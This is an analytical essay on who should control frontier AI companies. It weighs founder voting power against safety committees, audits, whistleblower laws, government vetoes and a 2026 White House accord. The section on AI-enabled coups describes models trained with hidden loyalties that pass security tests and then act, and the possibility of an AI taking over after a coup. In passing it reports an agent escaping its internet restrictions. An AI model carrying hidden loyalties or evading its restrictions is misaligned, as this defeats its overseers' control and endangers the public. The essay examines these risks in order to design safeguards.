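A catastrophic AI accident could harm anyone, but only shareholders elect directors, and founders can outvote most other shareholders. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent while claiming to respect democracy. Because this objection is about consent, it would apply even to a founder who never made a mistake.

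Amodei and Altman accept much of this criticism. In a November 2025 interview on CBS's *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," he answered, according to Fortune (2025). He also said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and called for regulation.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote in April that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and "not just" from AI laboratories. That month, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, he compared the struggle over advanced AI to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*, in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. The only solution he could think of was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". He also said he was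 proud of having resisted Musk's attempt to control OpenAI.

Yet both men continue to make these decisions. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because if Amodei resigned or closed Anthropic, voters would not take over his decisions, and less careful competitors might gain. He also thinks governments are too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello.

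In September 2026 CBS asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he might give it to the right combination of governments rather than to one, because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He then spoke of oversight or joint governance by elected governments, which he said would take years to arrange. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Garrison Lovely's article in Obsolete, reproduces the exchange.

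The excuse that someone worse would take over applies only to concessions that competitors could exploit. A leader who believes that a few people should not decide can give up some power without slowing down, for example by letting outsiders veto a release that fails agreed safety tests. By this standard, Amodei's record is mixed. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its systems. But less than a year after Amodei told CBS of his discomfort, Anthropic asked shareholders to give him and six colleagues a permanent majority on most matters.

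Altman's record is also mixed. He has no voting control and says that OpenAI's nonprofit will keep governing the company. But Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* criticises OpenAI's part in an Illinois bill as "a company writing rules to limit its own accountability". Critics have similar suspicions about Amodei. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) notes that Anthropic can afford the rules he wants. Self-interest does not make a rule bad, but it is a good reason not to let the companies write it alone.

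Anthropic's founders can partly defend their special share on the grounds that it took votes from investors, not from the public. Under one vote per share, a fund with 5% of Anthropic would have more say than the whole population of a country where nobody owned its stock. The legitimacy argument therefore supports giving power to public authorities, who answer to people with no shares, but gives little support to equal voting among shareholders. OpenAI is already slightly accountable in this way, since voters in Delaware and California elect the attorneys general who supervise its nonprofit.

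Lovely goes further, arguing that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such AI at all, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else. In 2023 Anthropic consulted about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide Claude. Lovely regards this as little more than market research, because the company chose whether and how to use the answers.

Legislators have mostly chosen not to ban or restrict advanced AI, but their inaction is not good evidence of public consent, because they may not understand a new danger and the companies are lobbying them. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported in November 2025 that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety. In a democracy, people may generally do what the law does not forbid, but Congress represents only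 Americans, and an accident could harm people anywhere. Millions of people willingly use chatbots, but that does not mean they have agreed to the risks of the next product.

### Taking power without anyone's help

The legitimacy argument would become far more urgent if a company's leader could take control of a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. A coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse or warn others. Plotters with AI that can do these people's work would no longer need their cooperation.

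They describe three ways this could happen:

- Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them.
- The head of an AI project could train models with a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test, for instance, and then carry out a coup once an army had deployed them.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its skill in hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to gain power until nobody could stop them.

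A rough calculation shows how much a plot's chance of success depends on the number of people it needs. Suppose that each person would go along with the plot 90% of the time, and that one refusal is enough to stop it. A plot that needs 50 people succeeds with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. If AI does most of the work and only five people are needed, its chance rises to 59%. The exact numbers mean little, because real plotters can replace people who refuse, and people are more willing to act when others do.

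Leaders of AI companies are restrained by their dependence on staff. In 2023, that dependence let OpenAI's employees reverse their board's decision and bring back a chief executive, but employees could use the same power to stop one. AI agents that had taken over their jobs would not threaten to resign unless somebody had trained them to refuse certain orders. Claude was helping to write 90% of Anthropic's code in November 2025, according to CBS News, but the company still had more than 2,000 employees, so its leaders were far from able to manage without people.

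There is no public evidence that the head of any AI company has attempted anything like this. Users quickly caught Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions because they could see its searches. A model deliberately trained to hide its loyalty would be much harder to catch.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei ranks by severity those he fears might use AI to seize or abuse power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and his own industry, AI companies. The companies have the computers, the models and the expertise, and some can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users every day. Amodei thinks they could try to brainwash those users.

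He writes that the companies mainly lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. Even so, he thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate, because it exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. This conclusion is awkward for Anthropic, which relies heavily on corporate governance, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust is not an ordinary form of it.

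Founder control makes this danger worse in one respect, because directors who noticed a founder diverting computing power to a private project could not easily remove the person who elects them. But a plot would depend more on access to models and computers than on votes, so equal voting rights would offer only limited protection. A senior engineer with no shares might be able to plant a hidden loyalty in a model, which a controlling shareholder without that access could not do.

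A leader who used AI to seize power might not keep it for long. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that such a leader would have to trust the AI and could hardly use people to supervise it. If the AI had aims of its own, the coup would make it easier for the AI to take over.

### Would boards, rivals or governments do better?

Anyone who expects to be wrong sometimes should want at least a few colleagues who are free to disagree. Defenders of founder control can say that boards and markets also make mistakes. A board full of the founder's friends would be little better than the founder alone, and investors may want a reckless release more than the founder does. But the fact that these checks can fail does not justify removing every independent one.

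A better defence is that somebody must be able to order a stop at once. When an OpenAI agent slipped past its internet restrictions in September 2026, the company stopped the training run within hours, and waiting for a board meeting would have been foolish. But one person could have the power to halt a run or a release without the power to go ahead alone, and a majority could decide whether to resume.

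Giving every judge a permanent veto would go too far. If each of seven independent judges wrongly objected to a safe model 10% of the time, at least one would block it in 52% of cases. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If an objection instead only paused the release until a majority vote, the seven judges would let a safe model go ahead 99.7% of the time. The pause would delay the company by days or weeks, which usually matters less than a release it cannot take back.

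Competitors are another check, because no company can easily dominate a country while others have models nearly as good. This is the main reason not to hand all decisions to one careful developer. But each additional company adds to the chance that someone releases a dangerous model. Competition could also stop being a check. Amodei warns that if each generation of AI helps to build the next, the leader might gain a "runaway advantage" and pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up.

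State control would concentrate power too. A government already has an army and police, which is presumably why Amodei ranks even democratic governments as a greater danger than AI companies. This is a good argument against handing every frontier model to one president or prime minister, but a weaker one against laws and inspections, which let a government restrain a company without running it. Sharma and Monalisa also point out that governments have an advantage over companies, because people can vote a government out and challenge its laws. That advantage depends on elections and courts, which a leader with an army of obedient machines might be able to ignore.

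## Proposed limits on a controlling founder

Some proposed limits change who holds votes, board seats or the right to sue within the company. Others, such as audits and government vetoes, come from outside. A limit that works only when the founder agrees is of little use, so a fair test is whether it would have changed a decision over the controller's objection. Two useful test cases are Zuckerberg's decision in April 2020 to keep Instagram's cosmetic-surgery filters against his executives' advice, and xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, the day after Grok had praised Hitler.

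### Ending the extra votes after seven years

The Council of Institutional Investors wants every newly listed company with unequal voting rights to have the seven-year sunset clause it asked SpaceX to adopt. The founder could not extend the deadline alone, because public shareholders would vote on any extension as a separate class.

A founder can avoid these limits by leaving the sunset clause out of the charter before the listing, and can then vote down any later attempt to add it. The Council has therefore petitioned NYSE and Nasdaq to require sunset clauses and has drafted a federal law that would do the same. Neither effort had succeeded when SpaceX and Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in 2026 without sunset clauses.

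Investors may also find it harder to campaign together. Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions* (2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, warned in October that investors who coordinate their votes through an organisation may legally count as a group, which brings extra disclosure duties. Weeks earlier the SEC had proposed rescinding Rule 14a-8, which shareholders use to get proposals such as equal voting onto a company's ballot.

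If Meta's super-voting shares had expired seven years after its 2012 listing, Zuckerberg would have lost his majority in 2019, and his current stake would give him only about 13.5% of the votes. Other shareholders could then have replaced him over the Instagram filters, but they probably wouldn't have, given that in 2026 only 11% of the outside vote supported even a report on child safety and executives' pay.

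A sunset would do less at SpaceX, because Musk owns so much of the company. If each share had one vote, he would have 48.4% of the votes, counting his options. If holders of 80% of the other shares voted, he would still have about 54% of the votes cast.

A sunset could also end a careful founder's protection from investors. If the Anthropic founders' special share expired in November 2033, their votes would fall from about 61% to about 22%, or to around 4% if they had also given away 80% of their stock with its votes. Suppose Dario Amodei then wanted to hold back a model for a year. Investors could elect three directors who opposed the delay, and those three would need only one more vote to replace him. Anthropic might lose its protection from investors just when its models had become much more dangerous. Shareholders could vote to extend the founders' control, but they would probably do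 so only if they expected to profit.

A narrower clause might avoid this by letting founders use their extra votes after seven years only to defeat attempts to remove them over a safety delay. But someone would have to decide what counted as a safety delay, and a founder facing removal would be tempted to describe almost anything that way.

### Committees, trusts and lawsuits

A safety committee could be a stronger check if the charter required its consent before the company released a model that had failed certain tests. The same rule could cover publishing weights or resuming a paused training run. The OpenAI nonprofit's safety committee can already halt a release.

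A founder could get around such a committee by replacing its members, cutting its budget or having loyal staff report that the model had passed. To prevent this, the charter would have to let someone else choose the members, give them their own testers, and require their consent before anyone changed these rules. The committee would also need a broad remit, since it could have delayed Grok 4 only if its tests had covered hateful posts.

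A trust or foundation that appoints directors can affect any decision the board can make, and it does not have to wait for a failed test. But it acts by replacing people, which would have been too slow to stop a launch that came a day after the warning. It also needs a firm majority of the board, which Anthropic's trust lacks. Its own directors need to be separate from the company's, but OpenAI's Foundation shares most of its directors with the company. Founders can weaken a trust by influencing who sits on it, or by threatening to leave and take the staff with them.

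Another proposal would let more people sue when a public benefit corporation neglects its stated purpose. Delaware now limits that right to large shareholders, but could extend it to small shareholders, employees or the attorney general.

A founder with enough votes and a willing board can usually end a company's public benefit status, as happened at xAI by May 2024, and Meta never had it. A lawsuit based on that status would therefore have failed at the start at either company. Even at Anthropic, which has that status, letting more people sue would change little unless Delaware also made courts less deferential to directors.

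All these arrangements need the founder's agreement unless a law or stock exchange requires them. Anthropic's founders set up a trust voluntarily, but Musk and Zuckerberg have shown no sign of wanting one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control that each company promised to adopt:

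- Internal controls would monitor models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.
- An internal team would check that these controls worked and fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor would assess them too.
- An independent committee of the board would oversee the work and receive the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no consequences for a breach, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). In the same article, Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complains that companies can "define what counts as safety". There is also no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

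A controlling founder could keep every promise in the accord and still release a model that worried the auditor. The company chooses the auditor, and the founder elects the directors on the committee. Under the accord's text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee must make sure that the company fixes problems, but the company does not have to fix them before releasing a model.

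The accord might still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Someone harmed by a model could ask in court why its developer skipped an audit that competitors carried out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating several AI companies over possibly deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), so falsely claiming to have followed the accord would be risky.

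On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders include director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and senior Pentagon official Emil Michael. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the force had adopted its charter by mid-October. The force also told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due in February 2027.

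On 3 December members of the task force met the signatories and agreed on dates. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, so from January outsiders can at least ask each company who its auditor is. The companies are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. A White House statement, quoted in the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post, says they will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date.

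The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A founder who disliked a proposed standard could cite the antitrust risk as a reason to reject it.

### Audits required by law

Illinois became the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

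Large developers must also publish a safety framework and update it every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises what the framework must cover, including catastrophic risks, internal governance and the dangers of models that a company uses only internally. The company must publish a report before deploying a new model, and there are rules for publishing audit results.

The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, not whether a model is safe enough to release. A founder who wants few constraints can therefore write a framework with weak targets, like xAI's for dishonesty. Audits are more useful against a company that breaks its own rules, as Devin Kim accuses xAI of doing.

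California's new laws create a process for validating AI auditors, according to a one-line description by Crowell & Moring. Validation could keep out firms that lack the skill to test a frontier model, but it does not give an auditor the power to stop a release.

### Whistleblowers and resident evaluators

An employee can report a safety concern at any time, while an auditor may come only once a year. The Illinois law creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, also protects some employees. Connecticut has adopted a narrower law on internal reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

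These laws can cover any kind of safety decision that an employee knows about. A founder can respond by telling fewer people, or by finding another excuse to dismiss someone. Kim lost his job before the California law took effect. If a manager ignored Musk's instructions on testing, as Kim says, a protected channel to the board might have helped Musk as well as the public.

When the founder is the problem, a warning has to reach someone who can act on it, and that can take years. State governments did not get Meta to agree to withdraw the Instagram filters from minors until 2026.

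Evaluators placed inside a company, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, may notice a danger sooner than an annual auditor. But they work there at the company's invitation, and a founder who disliked their findings could end their access unless a contract or law guaranteed it.

### A government veto

A golden share is a special share that lets a government veto particular decisions without owning the whole company. The American government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of Nippon Steel's takeover of the company, and can use it to block steps such as moving production abroad. A similar share in a frontier developer could require the government's consent to release a model that had failed certain tests, or to publish its weights.

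The founder could not outvote this share, because the decision would need its holder's consent. But a founder could refuse to issue one unless a law required it. A founder could also move the work to another company, which Musk could do fairly easily because SpaceX's charter largely lets him compete with it. No government is publicly known to hold such a share in any of the five American developers.

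Congress could create a similar power without a share. Tam reports that several bipartisan bills would require independent audits or tests before deployment or create ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November. The FRONTIER Act, which provides for independent evaluation, was also pending.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) puts them at 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, and predicts they will examine how companies test models before release. Their majorities allow them to demand documents, but are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

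### Which measures would have overruled the founder?

The table applies the test to the Instagram filters and Grok 4 as if each measure had already been in force at the time.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Would it have changed either decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-year sunset | Absent at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic | Possibly at Meta, but shareholders showed little interest; no at xAI, which had not listed |
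| Safety committee with a veto | OpenAI's nonprofit has one | Yes, if the founder could not replace its members and its remit covered the harm |
| Trust or foundation that appoints most directors | OpenAI has one; Anthropic's trust firmly controls three of seven seats | Possibly the filters; too slow for Grok 4 |
| Wider right to sue over a public benefit purpose | Not adopted in Delaware | No, since neither company was a public benefit corporation |
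| White House accord | Signed; first deadlines on 31 December | No |
| Annual audits (Illinois) | Audits begin in 2028 | No, though an audit might have exposed broken rules |
| Validation of auditors (California) | Signed into law | No |
| Whistleblower protection | In force in California; Illinois follows in January 2027 | Not directly, though a warning could have brought in regulators sooner |
| Evaluators inside the company | At Anthropic and OpenAI, by agreement | No, unless publicity changed the founder's mind |
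| State-held special share | None known at the five developers | Yes, if the veto covered the decision and the government chose to use it |

### Cost, captured auditors and secrets

Developers will object to the cost. An auditor's fee would matter little to a company like Anthropic, but waiting for approval could be expensive because its computing bills would continue during the delay. Complying with different laws in each state would add to the cost. Levi and colleagues describe a patchwork of state rules, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) stresses that Illinois, California and New York share the same basic template.

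A more serious problem is that auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001, earned more from Enron in 2000 for other services than for the audit. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in a two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. When they assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others check their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. AI regulators could copy this, though far fewer people can test a frontier model than can measure factory pollution.

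Outsiders could also leak a model's weights, or publish details that help attackers get around its safeguards. These risks are a good reason to limit what outsiders see and to publish only a summary of some findings, but not to keep them out altogether. Anthropic already limits METR's access in this way. The founder should not decide alone what to remove from a report, because he or she could remove embarrassing findings as well as secrets.

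### Political interference

Any government that can block a dangerous release can also use that power to punish a company or favour its competitor. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic over its limits on military use, and a senior Pentagon official now helps lead the task force that oversees the accord. With a special share, the government could have threatened to hold up Anthropic's next model until Amodei dropped those limits.

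Secrecy would make such abuse harder to detect. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning research institute. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials treat every company alike.

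A law could reduce the danger by letting officials stop a release only when a model fails a published test, requiring them to give reasons, and allowing the company to appeal quickly to a court. It should also bar officials from demanding that a company remove a safeguard. Officials could still unfairly delay a release for a few weeks, which would harm the company, but they could not use the veto to force a more dangerous model onto the market.
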